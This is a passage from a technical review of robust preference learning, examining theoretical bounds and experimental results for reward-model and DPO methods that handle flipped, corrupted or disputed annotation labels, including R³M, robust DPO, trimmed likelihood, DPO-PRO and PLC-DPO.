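The theorem applies at λ = 1, where R³M and the standard method are identical. It is therefore a guarantee for the standard method, which was supposed to be fragile, and it can't show that R³M is more robust. It also doesn't cover any of the experiments, which used λ between 0.1 and 0.9.

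The theorem also does not show that R³M identifies outliers. The bound on E_δ is not evidence of this, because most of the true shifts are zero, so E_δ is small even when every estimated shift is zero. With 1% corruption and C = 1, estimating zero everywhere gives an E_δ of at most 0.01 without detecting any wrong labels.

Choosing a smaller λ would not fix the argument. The proof requires λ to be at least as large as the pull of every clean pair, which is also the condition for leaving every clean pair unflagged. However, honest annotators make mistakes even on clear pairs. With B = 1, they pick the worse response 20% of the time when the reward difference is √2, and each of those labels has a pull of 0.80 if the fitted rewards are accurate. Leaving all of them unflagged requires λ to be at least 0.80, but then a corrupted label on the same pair also goes unflagged because it has the same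 pull.

### A shorter proof without the shifts

If the theorem is really about the standard loss, we can try to prove it without any shifts. The derivation below is not in the paper but uses the same tools.

Fit the rewards by ordinary maximum likelihood within the limit B. At the true rewards, the slope of the loss now has two parts. One is the usual random noise. The other comes from the s corrupted pairs, each of which can change the slope by no more than its pull, and so by less than 1. Measured in the same way as E_R, their combined effect is at most √(s/n). The curvature no longer depends on C, because no shifts enter the loss. With γ₀ = 1 / (2 + e^√(2B) + e^(−√(2B))), the result is

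E_R ≤ (8/γ₀²) · (s/n + C₀|S||A|/n).

For B = 1, γ₀ is about 0.157. The corruption terms of the two bounds compare as follows.

| Share of wrong labels | Theorem 4.4, with C = 1 | Direct bound for the standard loss, any C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | 0.28 | 0.032 |

The direct bound is almost nine times smaller, even though it includes the factor of one half that the original proof omits. It also covers labels that are certain to be wrong. The proof needs no further protection against wrong labels because the standard loss already keeps every pull below 1.

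The direct bound also avoids an inconsistency in R³M's noise model. Bukharin and colleagues assign probability σ(d + δ*) to the label "A preferred" and σ(−d + δ*) to "B preferred", where d is the true reward difference and δ* is the true shift. These probabilities add up to one only if δ* is zero. For example, they are 0.88 and 0.50 when d = 1 and δ* = 1. Chen and colleagues correct this by reversing the sign of the shift when the annotator prefers B, which changes the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12.

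The correction leaves the training algorithm unchanged, because the estimated shift already always favours the recorded label. It does affect the proof, because the slope at the true rewards is no longer pure noise on the corrupted pairs. Each corrupted pair can add a systematic error of less than 1, so together they add another term of order s/n to the squared bound, which worsens the constant but doesn't change the rate.

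### Why the regression result is stronger

In linear regression, the theory of ℓ1-penalised shifts is further along. Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, study the shift model from the regression section, with an additional ℓ1 penalty on the coefficients. Up to logarithms, they prove that the squared error of the coefficients is of order

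k/n + (s/n)²,

where k is the number of non-zero coefficients and s again the number of corrupted cases. With 1% corruption, s/n is 0.01 and its square is 0.0001.

If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with 100 coefficients and a million cases, a corruption term of s/n stays below the ordinary estimation error for up to about 100 wrong labels. A term of (s/n)² stays below it for up to about 10,000.

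Earlier proofs for the same estimator also gave bounds no better than s/n, which Dalalyan and Thompson call an artefact of the proof technique. Those proofs bounded the errors in the coefficients and the shifts together, as Bukharin and colleagues do. A joint bound probably can't be improved for the shifts, because only one observation determines each shift. The coefficients can be estimated much more accurately, since every observation carries information about them.

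Dalalyan and Thompson therefore analyze the problem in two steps. They first derive the joint bound, which shows that the total absolute error in the shifts is moderate. They then hold the estimated shifts fixed and ask how much their errors can affect the coefficients. If no combination of inputs is concentrated in a few cases, a property they call incoherence, only a small fraction of the error in the shifts carries over to the coefficients. Multiplying the total error by that fraction gives a coefficient error of order s/n, or (s/n)² when squared.

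This argument holds only under several conditions. Only the responses may be corrupted, not the inputs. The inputs must be incoherent, which Dalalyan and Thompson prove for normally distributed inputs. The share of outliers must also be below a fixed limit. Dalalyan and Thompson concede that their constants are "too large for being of any practical relevance". However, in a simulation with 1,000 cases and up to 25% outliers, the root mean squared error grew linearly with the share of outliers, as the theory predicts.

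The noise must also have thin tails, and this condition is the hardest to carry over to preferences. For a million cases and a failure probability of about 1%, the theorem uses a λ of about 12 standard deviations of the noise. Ordinary noise practically never reaches that level, but a corrupted response can exceed it by any amount, so λ can be set to flag only gross errors. A preference label, however, has only two values. If an honest annotator mislabels a clear pair by mistake, the result looks exactly like a malicious annotator's reversal, and no λ can separate the two from that pair alone.

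### When s/n is the best possible rate

For a table of rewards, the s/n in Theorem 4.4 reflects a real error rather than an artefact. Suppose there are 100 prompts with two responses each, annotators compare every pair equally often, and the better response always has a reward 1 higher than the other. If someone reverses all the labels for one prompt, 1% of the dataset is wrong, and with enough data the fitted difference for that prompt becomes −1 instead of 1. The squared error on that prompt is 4, so averaging over the 100 prompts gives E_R = 0.04, and reversing the labels for a second prompt doubles it.

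No method could correct this from the labels alone, because honest annotators would produce the same data if the true difference for that prompt were −1. Even the most cautious estimate, a difference of 0, would be off by 1 either way, so E_R would still be 0.01, which is exactly s/n.

The result is very different if the same number of flipped labels is spread evenly over the prompts. These figures are for the standard loss with unlimited data.

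| Share of labels flipped | E_R, all on one or two prompts | E_R, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.0022 |

Doubling the number of flipped labels doubles the error when the flips are concentrated and quadruples it when they are spread out, so the error follows the (s/n)² rate only when the flips are spread out. A table allows the damage to concentrate because each prompt's entries depend only on that prompt's labels. Dalalyan and Thompson give an extreme example of the same failure, in which every coefficient affects exactly one observation, so only the sum of coefficient and shift is identifiable, even without noise. The preference version of that example has one pair per prompt and a separate reward for every response.

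A reward model that shares features across prompts is closer to the regression setting, because correct labels on other prompts constrain the same weights. But if a group of wrong labels involves a feature that hardly any other pairs contain, such as a rare medical topic, the correct labels barely constrain that feature's weight, as in the table with one reversed prompt.

### Results for the logistic loss

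*ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems when malicious outliers corrupt the labels*, by Chinot (2019), comes closest to the regression result for preference data. It does not use shifts at all. Chinot considers any convex loss whose slope never exceeds a constant L, and proves that the error is at most of order

r + A·L·s/n.

Here r is the error without corruption, and A is larger when the loss is flatter around the best solution. The squared error has a corruption term of order (s/n)². The worked applications all use Huber's loss, but the general theorem covers any convex loss with a bounded slope. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has L = 1, so standard reward learning should also get the fast rate wherever Chinot's other conditions hold.

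One of those conditions explains why this does not contradict the example with the table. The corrupted labels can be anything, but the untouched examples must follow the clean distribution. An adversary who reverses every label of one prompt breaks this condition by removing that prompt from the untouched data.

Chinot's formula also gives a rough estimate of how much R³M's cap helps when λ is below 1. The cap lowers L from 1 to λ, but it also flattens the loss for every flagged pair, including honest ones, which increases A. With λ = 0.75 and pairs whose true reward difference is √2, L falls by 25%, but the curvature of the average loss around its minimum falls by 24%, so A·L hardly changes. On clear pairs, the cap weakens the honest labels about as much as the corrupted ones. If most pairs are near-ties that the cap does not affect, A stays almost the same and the corruption term can fall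 by up to 25%. In both cases, the rate is the same as for the standard loss.

Bukharin and colleagues bound only the error of the reward, but Chen and colleagues also bound the error of the trained policy. Their method, DPO-COV, combines R³M's shifts with a length penalty and a term that discourages responses unlike those in the data. They report error rates on corrupted data that match the best known rates for clean data. The example with the reversed prompt shows that this match can't hold when a fixed share of the labels is corrupted arbitrarily, so it must depend on the corruption becoming rarer or weaker as the dataset grows.

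They also explain that their proof uses the penalty to cancel the estimated shifts, which have no upper limit. A unit of shift lowers the loss by less than 1, so λ = 1 is always large enough to cancel them, but it also sets every estimated shift to zero. If reward differences never exceed some D, any λ of at least σ(D) does this too. Their rates can therefore support the use of shifts only if the rates also hold for some λ below σ(D).

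### From reward error to policy

A small E_R does not guarantee a good policy. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, object that the R³M theorem covers only the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that earlier work derives a policy bound from a reward bound. But that step needs further conditions, because E_R includes only the responses that annotators compared. The fitted reward of any other response could be far too high, and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward would then choose that response.

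Zhou and colleagues study this step for rewards that are linear in known features. Their adversary may inspect the whole dataset before changing a limited share of the labels. They show that RLHF and DPO both reduce to estimating the weights of a logistic regression, so one bound on the error in those weights covers both. If the policy maximises the fitted reward, its true reward falls short of the best possible by at most twice the distance between the fitted and true weights. Because the bound uses the unsquared distance, a squared error of 0.01 still allows a shortfall of up to 0.2.

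That bound requires accurate weights in every direction, even those with few comparisons in the data. Zhou and colleagues therefore also analyse a cautious policy, chosen to maximise the worst-case advantage over a reference policy across all weights that are plausible given the data. Its shortfall depends on how well the compared pairs cover a good policy's responses. Corrupted labels widen the range of plausible weights, and poor coverage multiplies the effect. The same wrong labels can therefore do little harm to a policy that stays close to the training responses but much more to one that moves away from them.

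## When wrong labels are not rare: methods built on other assumptions

A sparse outlier model needs most labels to be right. Recent measurements on real preference data make that doubtful and suggest that many odd labels are not mistakes.

### How often annotators disagree

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the answers of six language models. Each pair has four labels, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs. This includes pairs where one expert saw a tie and the other picked a winner, so the rate of outright contradiction is lower.

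Jha measured how often the two groups contradicted each other on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed among themselves and so did the experts. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because the selection favours easy pairs, although one way of resolving the split votes gives a rate of only 2.5% over the whole dataset. In MT-Bench, a second dataset, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items.

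Agreement rates allow a rough estimate of the error rate. If every pair has a right answer and two annotators err independently with probability e, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement among its human annotators and gives 60% to 75% for comparison. Under these assumptions, 80% agreement implies that 11% of labels are wrong, and 60% implies 28%. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite work that puts the noise above 25% in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which Bukharin and colleagues used for dialogue.

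Near-ties must account for some of the disagreement between experts and the crowd, but perhaps not all. Jha sorted the pairs by the difference in overall quality between the two models that wrote the answers. The expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of the pairs from closely matched models and on 51% of those from widely separated ones. This evidence is weak because a model's overall quality is a poor guide to the quality of a single answer, but it gives no sign that disagreement is confined to near-ties.

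Language models used as annotators add systematic errors. In Jha's tests, three open-weight judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places. When only the output format changed, from a structured object to a bare digit, one judge gave the same verdict on 47% of 500 pairs. Of the verdicts that switched winners, 146 moved from A to B and 3 from B to A. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. Such high agreement can come from accuracy or from a shared bias.

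Averaging can hide these disagreements. Expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of the six MultiPref models. But a reward model learns from each label separately, and Jha suspects, without having tested it, that the disagreements carry over to the reward model.

### When the odd label is a sincere preference

The sparse model treats any label that the fitted rewards can't explain as an outlier, and a minority with different tastes produces such labels. If two crowdworkers prefer one answer and two experts prefer the other, the labels it treats as corrupted depend on which group supplied most of the training data.

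Some disagreements over preferences have no correct answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that curates preference data, separates objective preferences from subjective ones that people may reasonably dispute, and asks whether a single reward model can capture the full range. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that merging annotators' labels makes it harder to serve diverse preferences, because the model earns the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not people agree.

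R³M can be defended on the grounds that its cap weakens minority labels without deleting them, but the strength of this defence depends on λ. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, 20% sincerely prefer B, and the pair has many labels. The fit settles where the opposing influences of the two groups balance.

| Method | Fitted share preferring B |
|---|---|
| Standard loss | 20% |
| R³M, λ = 0.75 | 19% |
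| R³M, λ = 0.5 | 12.5% |
| R³M, λ = 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Dropping the least likely 20% of labels | 0% |

The minority loses almost nothing at λ = 0.75, but at λ = 0.1, the value that Bukharin and colleagues chose for several robot tasks, the fitted rewards imply near-unanimous preferences. The defence therefore works best when the cap has the least effect.

The reward fitted with the standard loss reflects the 20% correctly, though the minority still has little practical influence, because a policy that maximises that reward will give everyone answer A. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends keeping each annotator's labels and fitting reward models that represent a distribution or mixture of preferences. Developers often don't collect or release the data this requires. Jha could not use PRISM for the comparison because only one participant rated each conversation.

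### A known flip rate

If wrong labels are common but random, one can model their rate and leave the individual errors alone. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label flips with the same probability ε, below one half. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, replaces the loss for a pair with

[ (1 − ε)(−log σ(m)) − ε(−log σ(−m)) ] / (1 − 2ε).

The second term subtracts a share of the loss for the reversed label. A true label is recorded correctly with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε. Averaging the corrected loss over these two cases cancels the reversed-label terms and leaves exactly −log σ(m) for the true label.

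Differentiating shows what this does to a single pair:

pull = σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

Robust DPO thus adds the same constant to every pair's pull. An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), averages the losses of the two possible labels with weights 1 − ε and ε. This subtracts ε from the pull instead. With ε = 0.1, the pulls are as follows.

| Margin m | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
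|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 |

Robust DPO corrects for flipped labels on average, but it doesn't limit the influence of any individual pair. A flipped pair at m = −3 pulls harder under robust DPO than under plain DPO. Robust DPO adds the same amount to every pair's pull, and because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, this strengthens the correct side more. In the earlier example, where 20% random flips turned a true preference of 90% into an observed 74%, robust DPO recovers the 90%.

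The assumed flip rate has to be about right. If a developer assumes 30% in that example, no true preference could produce an observed share above 70%, so the fitted reward difference grows without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice.

A flexible model with one label per pair has a worse problem. The corrected loss equals −log σ(m) − mε/(1 − 2ε), which decreases without bound as the margin m grows. The size of its gradient in m never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 2 at a rate of 40%. Training therefore keeps pushing a network that can memorise its labels to do so, on flipped pairs as well as correct ones.

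When the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features and the data cover those features well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall is of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

for d features and n pairs. Flips at a rate of 40% multiply the error by five, so the same accuracy takes 25 times as many pairs. But the error does approach zero with a constant share of wrong labels, whereas the R³M theorem needs that share to vanish. Random flips are a more favourable assumption than arbitrary corruption, and this is what it buys.

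The best independent figures come from Qu and colleagues, who used the same model (Llama-2 7B) and the same two tasks (summaries and dialogues) as Bukharin and colleagues, and flipped 20% to 40% of the labels. On summaries, robust DPO won 45% to 54% of its comparisons with plain DPO and lost 11% to 13%. Conservative DPO won only 11% to 14% of its comparisons with plain DPO and lost more often than it won.

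Is a correction necessary at all? Im and Li give conditions under which ordinary DPO, IPO and the hinge loss (SLiC) tolerate uniform flips. Their model has two clusters of prompts, with opposite preferences between the same two one-token answers, and training stops after a limited number of steps. With N examples, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays below

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

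as long as the flip rate is below one half by a margin of order ((2 + γ)/γ)·√(log N / N). Here c is a constant, d is the dimension of the model's internal representation and γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. For d = 4,096, as in Llama models, the exponential factor is 0.02 at γ = 0.1 and below one in a million at γ = 0.2.

With enough clearly separated data, plain DPO can rank new pairs correctly even when nearly half the labels are wrong. Im and Li found a similar dependence on the data when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about an assistant's personality. However, the result covers only which answer ranks higher, and it doesn't cover label errors that depend on content. Open-ended responses also seldom form two neat clusters.

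### An adversary who corrupts a fixed share

Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume almost the opposite, that an attacker inspects the finished dataset and changes up to a fraction ε of it in any way, altering the recorded behaviour as well as the labels. The attacker can therefore choose the extreme inputs that defeat Huber's loss in regression, so limiting the influence of large errors would not be enough.

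The method uses trimmed likelihood to find the rewards that best explain the most favourable (1 − ε) share of the pairs. Searching all subsets is infeasible, so the algorithm alternates between choosing the pairs and fitting the rewards to them.

1. Keep the (1 − ε)N pairs whose labels are most probable under the current rewards.
2. Refit the rewards to those pairs by maximum likelihood.
3. Stop when the likelihood improves by less than ε².

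The procedure starts with all rewards at zero, which gives every label probability one half, so the first selection is arbitrary. Mandal and colleagues prove that it reaches an approximate stationary point, which may not be the best solution. The alternation handles corrupted labels but not corrupted inputs, so before running it they rescale the inputs using a robust estimate of their spread and filter out the extreme ones.

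A second algorithm then computes a policy from the estimated rewards. If rewards and dynamics are linear in d features and the data cover every direction well, the policy's shortfall on tasks of H steps is of order H³√d · ε^(1−o(1)). The exponent approaches 1 as ε becomes small, but it is still far from 1 at realistic corruption rates. The exact ε factor is ε·exp(√log(1/ε)), which is 0.086 for 1% corruption, only slightly less than √ε = 0.1.

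Under weaker coverage assumptions, the guarantee worsens to order √ε at best, and computation becomes a serious obstacle. In one version, the number of calls to the second algorithm grows as d⁵/ε³. For 100 features and 1% corruption, that is 10¹⁶ calls, ignoring constants. In a refined version that uses a different coverage condition, the number of calls grows only as 1/ε.

None of these bounds shrinks to zero with more data, for the same reason as in the earlier example with the reversed prompt. The bounds also assume that the developer knows ε. Setting it too low leaves corrupted pairs in the fit, while setting it too high drops honest mistakes, which carry information about how close the options are. Suppose all labels are honest and every pair has a true reward difference of 2, so that 12% of labels favour the worse option. Trimming 10% of the data removes most of those labels and raises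 the fitted difference to 3.8.

Trimming did well in Luo and colleagues' simulation and in the robot tests, but the procedures used there were much simpler than the one in the theorem.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several agents, each with its own preference label on every comparison. It bounds how much any agent could gain by changing its strategy alone. The bound is again of order ε^(1−o(1)) when the data have full coverage, and √ε when they cover only an equilibrium and a single agent's departures from it. The procedures that achieve these two bounds are computationally intractable. If one accepts a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate through shared signals, the √ε bound still holds and the running time falls to quasi-polynomial, still slower than polynomial.

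### Uncertain preference probabilities

Distributionally robust methods minimise the loss under the worst distribution within some distance of the training data, without specifying which pairs are corrupted or the flip rate. Dr.DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), is one such method. However, *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that a flipped pair's influence on Dr.DPO does not shrink to zero as the model contradicts the label more strongly.

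Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that such methods also guard against unlikely prompts and responses, which are not where the uncertainty lies. Their method, DPO-PRO, trusts the text and doubts only the preferences. For each pair it needs an estimate q of the probability that people prefer A to B. It then trains on the least favourable probability p that satisfies

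(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

where ρ sets the amount of doubt. The least favourable p always lies on the side that contradicts the current model. If q = 0.7, ρ = 0.1 and the model already favours A, training uses p = 0.56. If the model favours B, it uses 0.84.

Since −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m) differ by exactly m, the result simplifies. With m as A's reward minus B's, DPO-PRO minimises

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m) + √(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|,

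apart from a limit that keeps p between 0 and 1. This is an ℓ1 penalty again, now on the margin instead of the shift, and it has the same power to produce exact zeros. With ρ = 0.1, any pair with q between 35% and 65% gets a fitted reward difference of zero. R³M sets most shifts to zero because it presumes that labels are sound. DPO-PRO sets the margins of disputed pairs to zero because it presumes that narrow majorities mean little.

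To test this, Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model, on the UltraFeedback dataset. They took the true preference probabilities from a reward model and mixed each one with its reverse in proportion α. The table gives the share of prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred answer.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
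| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

At α = 0.3, both rivals beat every version of DPO-PRO on the reward-model measures, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads on these measures at every noise level. With GPT-4o-mini as a second judge, Dr.DPO ranked first at α = 0 and α = 0.3, and DPO-PRO ranked first only at α = 0.6.

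The result at 0.6 also needs careful interpretation, because the labels at that level are worse than random. A true preference of 90% becomes 42%, and every probability ends up between 40% and 60%. With ρ = 0.1, the best margin for every pair is therefore zero, which is also the margin at the start of DPO training. The method does better there by not learning from the misleading labels, which is the right response but doesn't recover the true preferences.

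In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme in which staff can make only a few calls each week. With α = 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons with the functions in the training data, against 45.0% for DPO. Without noise, it won 35.3%, against 55.0% for DPO. There is no obvious reason why DPO-PRO would win almost twice as often when trained on worse data, so the size of the gain is hard to trust.

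The usual dataset has one label per pair, so q is 0 or 1, the penalty is zero, and DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO. To get values in between, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several votes, querying a language model repeatedly or converting a reward model's scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) derives such soft labels from multiple annotations in four public datasets, each with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 pairs. Even with four votes, the penalty is zero when all annotators make the same error, as happens when they share a bias.

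### Clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, works with single labels and takes near-ties seriously. It assumes that each label is in one of three hidden states and uses the policy's own margin as evidence. The method standardises the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. Call the result z. Each state then gets a score:

- clean: a constant plus z/τ₁
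- flipped: a constant minus z/τ₁
- tied: a constant minus |z|/τ₂

A softmax turns the scores into three weights that add up to one, and the temperatures τ₁ and τ₂ control how sharply these weights respond to the evidence. The weights mix three losses: the clean loss −log σ(m), the flipped loss −log σ(−m), and the tied loss log(1 + e^|m|), which pushes the margin towards zero.

For example, with equal constants, both temperatures at 1, and a pair with m = −3 and z = −2, the flipped state gets a weight of 0.96. The pair's pull drops from 0.95 to about −0.01, so it now points slightly away from the recorded label. PLC-DPO then blends this corrected loss with plain DPO, giving the correction more weight when one state clearly dominates. It uses only plain DPO during a warm-up period, because early margins contain little information.

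Cho and colleagues compared it with DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Its average win rate was 60.5%, against 55.5% for the next-best method. They also flipped labels at random and used the Vicuna prompts to compare a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with DPO trained on clean labels.

| Labels flipped | Dr.DPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51.3% | 55.6% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 46.3% | 55.0% | 65.6% |
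| 20% | 43.1% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| 30% | 33.8% | 56.9% | 61.9% |

PLC-DPO came first in every row. But Vicuna has only 80 prompts, so the standard error is about five points, and two methods did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%. Each result comes from a single run judged by a reward model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a larger model on 200 AlpacaEval prompts, PLC-DPO scored 56.75% and ROPO scored 56.5%.

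The weights are poor estimates of how many labels are wrong. With 5% of labels flipped, the flipped state had an average weight of 0.27, and with 30% it had 0.47. Some of the excess may come from errors already in the data. Standardising the margins also contributes, because a pair with a positive margin can still fall far below the average. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights guide training and do not establish whether an individual label is correct.

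The tied state helped most when ties were common. Replacing 30% of the pairs with exact ties widened PLC-DPO's lead over DPO from 8.3 to 18.5 points. PLC-DPO reached 68.5%, compared with 51.6% for *RE-PO*, which reweights a label and its reverse but has no state for ties. The evidence is weaker on ordinary data. MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie got an average tie weight of 0.100, compared with 0.081 for unanimous pairs. In one set of tests, removing the tied state lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flipped state lowered it to 51.6%.

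PLC-DPO doesn't require a flip rate, but the developer must set the two temperatures, the starting constants, and the strength and timing of the correction. The method also needs a policy that already ranks most pairs correctly. If the policy has learned a bias towards length, PLC-DPO will classify the labels that oppose the bias as flipped and train on their reverse, whereas R³M would only reduce their influence.

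### Learned weights

Qu and colleagues use a small network to weight each pair. It takes the pair's margin and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the DPO loss. To train the network without knowing which labels are right, they test whether the language model's preferences stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

1. Take a trial DPO step with the current weights.
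2. Translate some prompts into Chinese and back, keeping the responses unchanged.
3. Where the updated model is at least 60% confident about a pair, measure how well its preference holds up with the reworded prompt.
4. Adjust the weight network to improve that consistency, then take the real DPO step with the new weights.

They prove that ideal weights found in such a two-level procedure recover the preferences in clean data. But the proof uses clean labels in the outer level, and the practical method replaces those labels with consistency.

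These are win rates against plain DPO, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The fixed rule sets each weight to σ(m) without any learning. The last column is the share of the total weight that the learned method gave to flipped labels, calculated from the average weights.

| Task and flip rate | Robust DPO | Dr.DPO | Fixed rule | Learned weights | Flipped labels' share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 45.4% | 55.4% | 55.0% | 61.6% | 10% |
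| Summaries, 30% | 53.6% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 61.1% | 20% |
| Summaries, 40% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 49.4% | 61.1% | 33% |
| Dialogues, 20% | 44.5% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 15% |
| Dialogues, 30% | 49.9% | 60.6% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 24% |
| Dialogues, 40% | 41.4% | 39.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% | 39% |

On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the network halved the influence of the wrong labels. On dialogues with 40% flipped, it gave nearly the same average weight to flipped pairs (0.498) and the others (0.519), and its win rate was slightly below robust DPO's.

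The fixed rule deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. If the weight is held constant in each step, the pull is σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at m = 0 and only 0.045 at m = −3. The pull therefore fades for strongly contradicted labels, whereas R³M's never does. This one-line change came within about three points of the learned weights in three of the six settings, and it needs no translation or second network.

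The learned method works without a known flip rate or clean labels, but its results are sensitive to the confidence threshold. With 20% of labels flipped, raising the threshold from 60% to 70% cut the win rate on summaries from 61.6% to 50.9%. Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness. A model that always favours the longer response will do so however the prompt is reworded, so the weight network can't detect this bias by checking consistency.

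### The assumptions side by side

| Method | Assumption | Treatment of a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| R³M | Few labels are wrong | Caps its pull at λ | Flags honest mistakes and leaves wrong labels with a large pull |
| Robust DPO | All labels flip at the same known rate | Raises its pull, as for every other pair | Keeps pushing a flexible model to memorise every label |
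| Trimmed likelihood | An attacker corrupts at most a known share | Drops it, up to that share | Exaggerates rewards and deletes minorities if the share is too high |
| DPO-PRO | Estimated preference probabilities are somewhat off | Shrinks the margin if opinion is divided | Becomes plain DPO with one label per pair |
| PLC-DPO | Each label is clean, flipped or tied, and the policy's margin shows which | Mostly reverses it | Reinforces the policy's own biases |
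| Meta-reweighted DPO | Sound preferences survive a reworded prompt | Gives it a learned weight, usually lower for flipped labels | Barely separated wrong labels from correct ones on dialogues with 40% flips |
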